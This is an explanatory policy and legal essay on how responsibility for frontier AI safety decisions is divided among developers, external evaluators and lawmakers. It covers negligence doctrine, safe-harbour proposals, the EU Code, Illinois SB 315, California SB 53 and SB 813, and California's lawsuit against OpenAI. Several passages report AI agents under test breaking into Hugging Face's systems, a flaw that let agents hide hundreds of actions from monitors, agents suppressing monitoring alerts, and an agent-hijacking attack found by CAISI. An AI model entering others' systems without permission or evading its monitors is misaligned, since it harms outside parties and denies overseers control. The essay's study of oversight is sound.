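# Who is responsible for AI safety decisions: developers, external evaluators and the rules that could divide the duty between them

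## Who tests, who advises and who decides

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to decide whether a model's risks allow them to train it, use it inside the company or release it, and whether to restrict or withdraw it. Increasingly, they let outsiders examine the model or the company's safety practices before they make these safety decisions. These external evaluators may be non-profit research groups, private firms or government institutes. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties organisation, uses "third-party assessment" as the umbrella term for the assessment, evaluation, auditing or verification of AI systems by outsiders.

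The law has not settled who should answer for a release that goes wrong after an evaluator has assessed it. It could be the developer, the evaluator, both, or a third party that appointed the evaluator.

### From first test to launch

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because OpenAI publicly described several of the steps as it took them.

OpenAI ran the first tests itself. In early August its evaluation showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity, and the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the higher of two capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company measures dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they call for. In cybersecurity,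 a model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its tightened security rules.

OpenAI then announced that it would work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" to test the model. The company chose these testers and would recommend security controls to partners running the riskier tests. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had gathered more evidence, run additional evaluations and now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI made that judgement itself, whatever evidence went into it.

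Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders, next reviews whether the safeguards reduce severe risk enough. It then recommends deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI explained when it updated the framework in April 2025 that its leadership makes the final decision. According to Peters, a reporter at The Verge, OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee would also have the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns.

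OpenAI released Astra two days after the Critical rating, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, as described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The company had said it would limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The launch came less than a month after the "cannot rule out" statement.

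Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also makes the decision itself. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, staff draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy. The report then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outside reviewers, where Anthropic uses them, receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive more than a month after the executives' decision. Anthropic writes that it will try to have the outside review finished before the board's, and may require this later.

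### What an outsider can contribute

An outsider can enter this chain as a giver of evidence, an adviser, a certifier or a holder of a veto.

External evaluators most often provide evidence. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institute found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. This was valuable evidence about the product's security, but it was still up to OpenAI to decide what to do about the product.

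An adviser also makes recommendations. Before OpenAI launched gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The exercise was expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results and suggest improvements rather than repeat the work. The assessors gave structured recommendations over several weeks, working largely from material OpenAI had produced.

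A certifier reports whether a developer complied with a written standard. Anthropic commissions such a check about once a year, and its policy limits the check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore truthfully certify that the company followed every required step before a release that the reviewer thought reckless.

No outsider ordinarily has a veto over a release. The nearest thing at Anthropic is a rule that the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report when the company justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists four options for how evaluators could raise concerns: no formal procedure, or reporting to a senior employee, the board or a government body. It recommends the board, or a similar overseer,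 for serious or unresolved concerns now, and government as the practice matures. None of these options by itself lets the evaluator stop anything. Anthropic's policy says the best arrangement is probably one in which third parties determine whether each frontier developer's argument for safety is adequate. That would move the decision outside the company, but Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for the industry, which it cannot put into effect alone.

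In practice, most outsiders are evaluators who test or advisers who recommend, and one organisation may do both on the same job. The roles are still worth distinguishing because an evaluator can fail by running a bad test, while an adviser can fail by making a foolish recommendation from good test results.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about responsibility for AI safety often mean different things by the word. It can mean who decides, who must take care, or who pays if harm follows. A different party may be responsible in each sense. A company's executives decide on a release, while both the company and its evaluator may have a legal duty to take care. If harm follows, an insurer may pay for it, or it may go uncompensated.

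So far, legal action has targeted the company that made the decisions. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, that summer, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Filing the suit does not establish that OpenAI is liable.

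When someone fails in a duty to take care, the usual legal route to compensation is negligence, the part of civil law that lets people recover money for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. The person suing has to prove four things. Suppose a developer releases a coding agent that, when told to tidy one folder, wipes a dental clinic's appointment records.

1. **Duty.** The developer owed the clinic a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm it. This is easier to show if the clinic was a customer than if its records merely happened to sit on a customer's server.
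2. **Breach.** The developer did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done. If its own tests had shown the agent straying outside its folder, and it released the agent without a fix, the clinic has a strong point.
3. **Causation.** The carelessness led to the loss. The developer will say that it didn't if, for instance, someone at the clinic had overridden the agent's restrictions.
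4. **Damage.** The clinic lost something. A near miss gives it no claim, however careless the developer was.

An outside evaluation matters mostly at the second step. The developer will present a clean report as evidence of care, but a report that warned of the fault would help the clinic. The clinic could also sue the evaluator, but it would probably struggle at the first step, because the evaluator never dealt with the clinic and may not have known it existed.

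Lawmakers can change these outcomes with a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who meet stated conditions. The AI debate uses the phrase for two different protections, and someone could consistently support one and oppose the other. A developer safe harbour shields the developer, wholly or partly, from liability if it has, for example, passed an audit. People who would otherwise have had a claim, like the clinic, lose out. An evaluator safe harbour shields the tester from legal action over testing within agreed limits. Testing a model's safeguards often means trying to break them, which a developer's terms of use may forbid, so without some such protection an evaluator risks a lawsuit for doing the job well.

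### How the decision can end up with no one answering for it

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the patches.

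Suppose one of those patches fails and an agent does damage by the same route. As evidence that it took care, OpenAI could say that it invited respected outsiders in and fixed what they found. METR and Redwood could say that they only tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July and that nobody asked them to approve anything. Both answers could be true, though a court might well reject OpenAI's.

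The developer also has a lot of influence over what outside assessors examine. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wants them to cover and seven principles for their work, including allowing time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Two months later it began a first phase of embedded assessments, giving employee-like access to four outside organisations (named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The company linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord.

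Developers' own frameworks leave much of the decision about external testing to the developers themselves. Anthropic's policy provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues quote similar wording from OpenAI, which will work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind, which includes external evaluations "as appropriate". OpenAI's wording dates from 2025, and the company was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under such wording, a developer arguably breaks no promise by skipping outside testing, and it can cite any testing it does commission as evidence of care.

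Anthropic makes one firmer commitment, to complete a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is "dramatic acceleration", meaning AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because AI systems are doing the research.

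In November 2026 METR published its findings on this point, after a review that drew on about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the policy's threshold of two "has already been crossed", in a comment quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. thezvi gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up, so deciding whether it has crossed the threshold takes judgement, and the policy leaves that judgement to Anthropic. Two weeks later the company had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic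 har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story. Cotra's reading may or may not have influenced that step, but she had no power to require it.

Legislators and regulators have begun to require outside checks that were previously left to developers' discretion. Charnock and colleagues cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". They also cite Illinois' SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. Neither duty, as they describe it, gives the outside party the power to decide whether a model is released, and an annual compliance audit may not coincide with any particular release.

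In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) saw good reasons to hold AI developers accountable, since they have privileged knowledge and may be best placed to manage certain risks. It also saw good reasons to hold the businesses that deploy AI systems accountable. It counted evaluators among the actors in the AI value chain, along with fiduciaries, whom the law obliges to act in someone else's interest. The agency wrote that the division of responsibility among all these actors would need "attention and elaboration elsewhere".

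There are four competing views on how to divide responsibility. The first is that the developer stays responsible for its decision no matter whom it consulted. The second is that the developer should get some legal protection once an approved evaluator has passed it, and some proposals would have governments license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to do the approving. The third is that evaluators should answer for their own work, so that whoever runs a careless test faces consequences. The fourth is that developers should not choose or pay their evaluators, and that a third party should appoint them.

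## The view that the developer stays responsible

On this view, a developer that brings in an evaluator keeps its full duty to take care. The evaluator's report gives the developer more information, but the developer is still responsible for making a good decision.

The case for this view is that the developer chooses what to build, holds the model on its own servers and can restrict it or switch it off at any time. It knows far more than an outside evaluator can learn. METR and Redwood, for example, each had one researcher and about three weeks to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The developer also takes the revenue from a release. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a flaw in a model, that will usually be the company that trained it.

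Some of the worst harm can also happen before an evaluator has a release to assess. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was still testing them. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes its public safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. The complaint also says that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. An evaluator who examined the finished product before launch would have been too late to prevent the attack. One embedded in the company might have noticed it, but would still have needed OpenAI to shut the agents down.

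If a good evaluation report relieved the developer of part of its duty, it could shed a potentially huge liability for the price of an evaluation. That part of the duty would pass to a non-profit or small firm that could pay for very little of the harm, or to nobody.

State attorneys general took a similar position after the attack. In a joint letter, described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe.

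### What negligence law asks of a developer

Several frontier developers are based in California, where section 1714 of the Civil Code has, since 1872, made everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. This wording fairly easily covers a company running a model on its own servers. California courts presume that the duty exists and make exceptions only for clear reasons of public policy. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the state's supreme court listed the factors for deciding on exceptions, including how foreseeable the harm was, how burdensome prevention would be and whether insurance is available.

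An evaluator's warning makes a harm easier to foresee, but a developer can't protect itself by not asking for an evaluation, because the test is what a reasonably careful developer would have known.

One gap in negligence law that matters for AI concerns purely financial harm. In 2015 a gas leak drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles suburb, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that they couldn't recover purely economic losses in negligence. The dental clinic whose records an agent wiped could face the same problem. It has a claim if a court treats the records as damaged property, but if the court sees only lost bookings, the clinic may have no claim against a developer with which it had no special relationship.

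Misuse is another difficulty, because when a criminal uses a model to attack someone, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. That argument is much weaker when the developer's own agents do the damage without anyone directing them.

### What changes when the developer hires someone

American courts generally don't hold people liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor they hired. The contractor controls how the work is done and can insure against mistakes. How much this rule protects a developer depends on whose carelessness led to the harm.

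Suppose an evaluator runs a model on its own servers and sets up the test badly, and the model attacks a stranger's website. The evaluator was careless, so the rule would ordinarily protect the developer, provided the developer had chosen a competent evaluator and given it sensible instructions.

Suppose the evaluator misses a dangerous flaw and the developer releases the model. The release is the developer's own act, and the contractor rule doesn't excuse the hirer's own carelessness, so a court would ask whether the developer reasonably relied on the evaluator's report. A developer that gave the evaluator two days with an early version would struggle to show that it did. One that gave generous access and had no other reason for doubt might well win, and the people harmed would then get nothing from the developer.

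A non-delegable duty would change that result, because its holder stays liable even after hiring someone competent to perform it. The leading California example is *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), in which a driver's brakes failed and she hit another car. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes carelessly, and she had no reason to know. The state's supreme court held her liable for the mechanic's negligence, though it refused to make drivers liable when nobody had been careless. She could try to recover the money from the mechanic, as a developer might from its evaluator.

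Anyone who wants the developer to keep full responsibility could ask the courts to treat safety testing like brake maintenance. The comparison is strongest for models that could help someone build a weapon or disable a power grid, because the court in *Maloney* relied on the grave physical danger of a badly maintained car. It is much weaker for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

Courts also make an exception for inherently dangerous work. Someone who hires a demolition crew can be liable if the crew fails to take the special precautions that demolition obviously needs. The exception could plausibly cover testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, and a developer that has rated the model "Critical" for cyberattacks can hardly say that it didn't recognise the danger. But courts developed the exception for injury and physical damage, so it doesn't fit password theft well.

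No court appears to have applied either exception to a frontier developer, or to have decided when a developer may reasonably rely on an outside evaluation. So the view is supported only by general law, and its strongest version, which holds a careful developer responsible for an evaluator's carelessness, would require a court to extend the law or a legislature to change it.

### Why passing a test is only evidence of care

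In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast of the United States when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of the tugs, Judge Learned Hand still held these owners responsible. He reasoned that an industry's usual practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but that a whole industry can lag behind, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

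The case applies to AI because the industry is still working out its safety practices, and some of them look weak. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain them through written instructions. Showing that competitors did the same would help a developer in court, but wouldn't settle the matter. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports a related point from OpenAI's spokesperson, who said that California's suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified.

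Obeying a regulation usually isn't a complete defense either. In 2003 an earthquake brought down an old building in Paso Robles, California, and killed two women. A city ordinance had given the owners until 2018 to strengthen it. A jury still found them negligent, and in *Myrick v. Mastagni* (2010) an appeals court upheld the verdict. By the same reasoning, a developer might be liable for a careless release even if a law requiring an audit had not yet taken effect.

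Compliance can still persuade a jury, particularly if the evaluator had good access and applied a sensible standard. Lawmakers can also make compliance a complete defence, as supporters of a developer safe harbour want.

Breaking a rule can count for more in court than following one. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that someone was careless if they broke a law meant to prevent a certain kind of injury and so caused that injury to a person the law was meant to protect. The person who broke the law can rebut the presumption. It is unsettled how the presumption would apply to the new AI laws.

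### Laws that bring outsiders in

The most detailed rules on outside testing are European. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

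Under Appendix 3.5 of that chapter, companies that sign commit to having outsiders test a model for systemic risk in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must know the particular risk area, have experience testing models, maintain adequate information security and agree to protect confidential business information. To be independent, an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. It is debatable whether an evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer meets this standard.

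A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already had a full risk assessment. It can also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The Code gives a public call of at least 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

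The developer makes that decision whether or not it found an evaluator. Under the Code, companies divide responsibility for systemic risk among their own managers and staff, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. This is close to Hand's position on the tugs, because keeping to the standard helps the developer but the authority can still ask whether it did enough.

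Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a company's audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each annual audit covers the company's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, screening for conflicts of interest and publication of the report.

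In Illinois, the developer faces the penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce them. Lawmakers added an amendment stating that the Act gives private citizens no right to sue, as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported before the governor signed. People harmed by a model would therefore have to rely on general law such as negligence, where a bad audit could help their case.

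The developer writes its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks only whether the company meets the Act's requirements. A company could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak framework. That would be a serious flaw if passing gave the company immunity, but under Illinois's arrangement it can still face a claim that a careful developer would have done more.

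California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework and follow it, but the law doesn't require outside evaluation. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the company's report on each new model must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The law's duties add to those under other laws and don't replace them.

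SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives government the means to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) uses its title phrase for this approach and concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. A separate measure, SB 813, begins work on standards for independent verification organisations.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An AI system could ruin dozens of businesses without approaching those thresholds, so general law has to cover most of the harm people are likely to suffer.

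New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now largely follows SB 53 in which developers it covers and what they must publish. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalties match those in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the act, too, requires no independent audit. A developer covered by both laws can therefore release a model that no outsider has tested, as long as the developer is honest about that.

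### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first state lawsuit specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Bonta summed up his view of the duty as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place".

Bonta makes two legal claims against OpenAI. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Here the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its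 social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

California argues that AI companies, "like any business", must develop their models "safely, transparently, responsibly, and in accordance with law", and that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from their experiments. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company broke its own policies, including the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

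The 80 or so losses of control that the state cites are incidents OpenAI itself reported from its testing, not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders.

Neither claim is for negligence, so the court may never decide what care a developer owes to someone its model harms. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026, over ChatGPT's effects on users, includes negligence and product liability claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). That lawsuit could test the developer's duty of care sooner, though on quite different facts.

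California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants' penalties would total $400,000. It might count differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. NPR reported that the state was also seeking damages, but the complaint's title lists only an end to the nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. The owners of the systems that agents broke into would have to sue separately for compensation.

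The state's opening allegations concern OpenAI's own test environment and its failure to watch its agents. They name no outside evaluator, though they mention that third parties as well as OpenAI found further attacks. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. Those reports might show that OpenAI responded responsibly, but they can't show that it was careful in July.

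No court had ruled on the claims by 17 November. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter the following Sunday, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported no new developments in the case.

A separate lawsuit raises the problem of whether developers could pay. On 12 November four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a document that Anthropic filed for its planned share sale. The groups say Anthropic warned in it that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. If so, a developer could be wholly responsible for a catastrophe and still be unable to compensate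 most of its victims. Sharing the liability with an evaluator, which would have far less money, would hardly help.

### Whether developers would stop inviting evaluators

Holding developers solely responsible could discourage them from finding out about their own risks. If an evaluator reports ten problems and the developer fixes nine, but the tenth hurts someone, the report is evidence that the company knew about it. In California, a company that ignored a serious warning could face punitive damages if its conduct amounted to a conscious disregard for safety. A developer that expects this might invite fewer evaluators or give them easier questions.

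The OpenAI suit gives the worry some support, because California drew partly on the company's own disclosures. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed this. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research paper finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

Staying ignorant doesn't protect a developer from liability. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* didn't know that a storm was coming, and they lost because they should have had the means to know. If a developer skipped tests that other companies considered normal, its opponents could cite that against it. Secrecy doesn't stop an investigation either. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, and when he judged its answers inadequate, he made the lack of information part of his case.

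Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code already bars people suing for negligence from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless before it. A developer can therefore fix its monitoring after an attack without the fix counting as an admission. The rule doesn't cover a report that warned of the problem before the attack.

Developers have also been inviting evaluators without any general legal protection. OpenAI let CAISI test ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and began embedded assessments in 2026. This suggests that liability hasn't stopped outside scrutiny altogether, though OpenAI chose the terms and was under political pressure by the time it began the embedded programme. Liability may instead lead companies to narrow what evaluators look at or ask them to put less in writing.

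Lawmakers can make evaluation compulsory, as Illinois has done with its annual audit, so that it doesn't depend on the developer's willingness. Publishing the report also makes it harder to hide. But a rule can require a report more easily than candour, and an auditor still depends on staff who will answer awkward questions.

A state could also keep the report out of court without changing the developer's duty. Oregon did this for environmental audits in 1993, giving companies a legal privilege that covered many of their internal findings, and other states followed. The US Environmental Protection Agency opposed such laws because they kept information about pollution secret. A similar law for AI would give developers a reason to look hard for problems while leaving them liable for the harm. The dental clinic could still sue the developer, but it could not use the document most likely to prove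 its claim.

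## The view that an approved evaluation should protect the developer

A developer that invites outside evaluators pays for the work, shows them its secrets and may end up with a report that helps people who sue it. Supporters of a developer safe harbour want to give it legal protection in return, provided that a government-approved evaluator has passed its model. They disagree about how much protection it should get, and the law California eventually passed gives almost none.

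### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the basic design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialist knowledge to turn what the public wants into technical rules, and that companies left to regulate themselves don't answer to the public. So they would divide the work:

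1. The government decides what result it wants, for instance a maximum rate of serious accidents for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve that result.
3. It requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets them choose which one.
4. It monitors the results and takes away the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

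Regulators would compete for clients, which gives them a reason to find cheaper and better ways of testing, but also a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing their licence is supposed to discourage leniency.

The threat works if the government can measure the result. Car accidents are common enough to count, but a model might help someone build a biological weapon once in ten years or never, so several years without an attack would be weak evidence that the regulator was any good. Officials would then have to judge the regulator's methods, which takes expertise the plan assumes they don't have.

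Hadfield and Clark would require companies to take part, so their plan doesn't need a reward. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked briefly in the White House in 2025, proposed voluntary participation with a reward in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that opts in must meet the safety and security standards of a private body licensed by the government, and the body audits it every year. In exchange, the developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. It loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government can withdraw the licence of a body that ignores violations.

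Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a similar scheme to state legislators as the independent verification organisation (IVO) model. It sponsored SB 813 in California, where a bill's sponsor is the outside group promoting it.

### Why supporters don't want to leave it to the courts

Lawsuits are slow. The appeals court ruled seven years after the Paso Robles earthquake. A frontier developer could replace its flagship model many times in that period, so courts would often rule on systems nobody uses any more. A private body could revise its tests every few months and examine a model before it hurts anyone.

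Supporters also doubt that courts would judge well. A jury with no technical background would have to decide what a careful developer should have done, already knowing how the accident happened, which makes almost any failure look foreseeable. Juries in different states could reach different answers on the same facts. A developer therefore can't know in advance how much testing is enough, and might hold back a useful model or spend money on lawyers rather than safety.

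The strongest argument for protection, though, is that it gives the evaluator some power. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI stood to lose no legal protection by ignoring the flaws. A certifier whose approval protects a developer from large claims could demand a repair and expect to get it, because losing the certificate would mean losing the protection.

American law already contains protections of this kind. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery, and the US Supreme Court held that he couldn't sue the manufacturer under state law over the device's safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a detailed review, and Congress had barred states from adding different requirements. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court let a musician keep her damages for losing an arm after a drug injection,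 although the FDA had approved the drug's label. Congress hadn't given prescription drugs the protection it gave devices.

In both cases, a public agency had to approve the product before anyone could sell it. Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act is closer to the AI proposals. It gives a business an affirmative defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches, meaning that the claim fails if the business proves in court that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The original version of SB 813 would instead have let a developer simply produce a certificate.

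### SB 813 begins as an immunity bill

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill called the certifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organisations", or MROs. The Attorney General would designate them for three years at a time. Anyone sued for an injury or property damage caused by an AI model or application would have an affirmative defence if an MRO had certified it at the time. The defence would fail only against claims of intentional misconduct.

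This protection was much broader than the one Ball proposed the following month. It covered a model's own malfunctions as well as customers' misuse, and it protected reckless companies. It would also have protected the businesses that deployed a certified application and the people who used it, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the bill's first committee hearing.

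The committee's analysis describes a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Because the company didn't intend the death, the family could recover nothing from it or from the developer. The analysis suggests the family might conceivably turn to the Attorney General, who designated the certifier, but even that is doubtful because California law generally protects the state from lawsuits over its licensing decisions.

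The committee's staff supported independent evaluation and thought that the trust it earned might be enough of a reward. They objected to the immunity because people injured by a certified product would have to bear losses that someone else carelessly caused. They also expected certified companies to stop looking for new risks. A business deploying the software would have a reason not to look, since discovering a danger could help someone prove that the business had acted intentionally.

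Another objection was that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Hadfield and Clark's answer is for the government to monitor results closely, but under SB 813 the Attorney General couldn't modify an MRO's plan and had to rely largely on the MRO's own annual report and its audit of its own independence. A coalition including the Children's Advocacy Institute pointed out that the bill seemed to require at least one designation, even if no applicant was good enough.

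The coalition also doubted whether any organisation other than Fathom could qualify. Fathom had told the committee that only a handful could, including itself. The bill's sponsor was therefore hoping to sell the certificates that would protect its customers from lawsuits. An organisation that knows how to evaluate AI will naturally have opinions about evaluation law, and this financial interest doesn't refute Fathom's arguments, but it makes the weak checks on certifiers harder to excuse.

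The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people suing companies, argued that the immunity was unnecessary. A developer can already tell a jury that it met a certifier's standards if they are good, and it shouldn't be protected by meeting them if they are poor. Supporters could reply that a developer that wins at trial has still paid for years of litigation, so a defence that ends a case early is worth much more to it than a good argument for the jury.

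### The bill loses its protection

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defence, and the committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. The version of 1 May 2025 contained a rebuttable presumption instead. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if the model was certified by an MRO at the time of the injury. The person suing could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary" to it. The presumption protected only the developer, so a business that deployed the model would have to defend itself without it.

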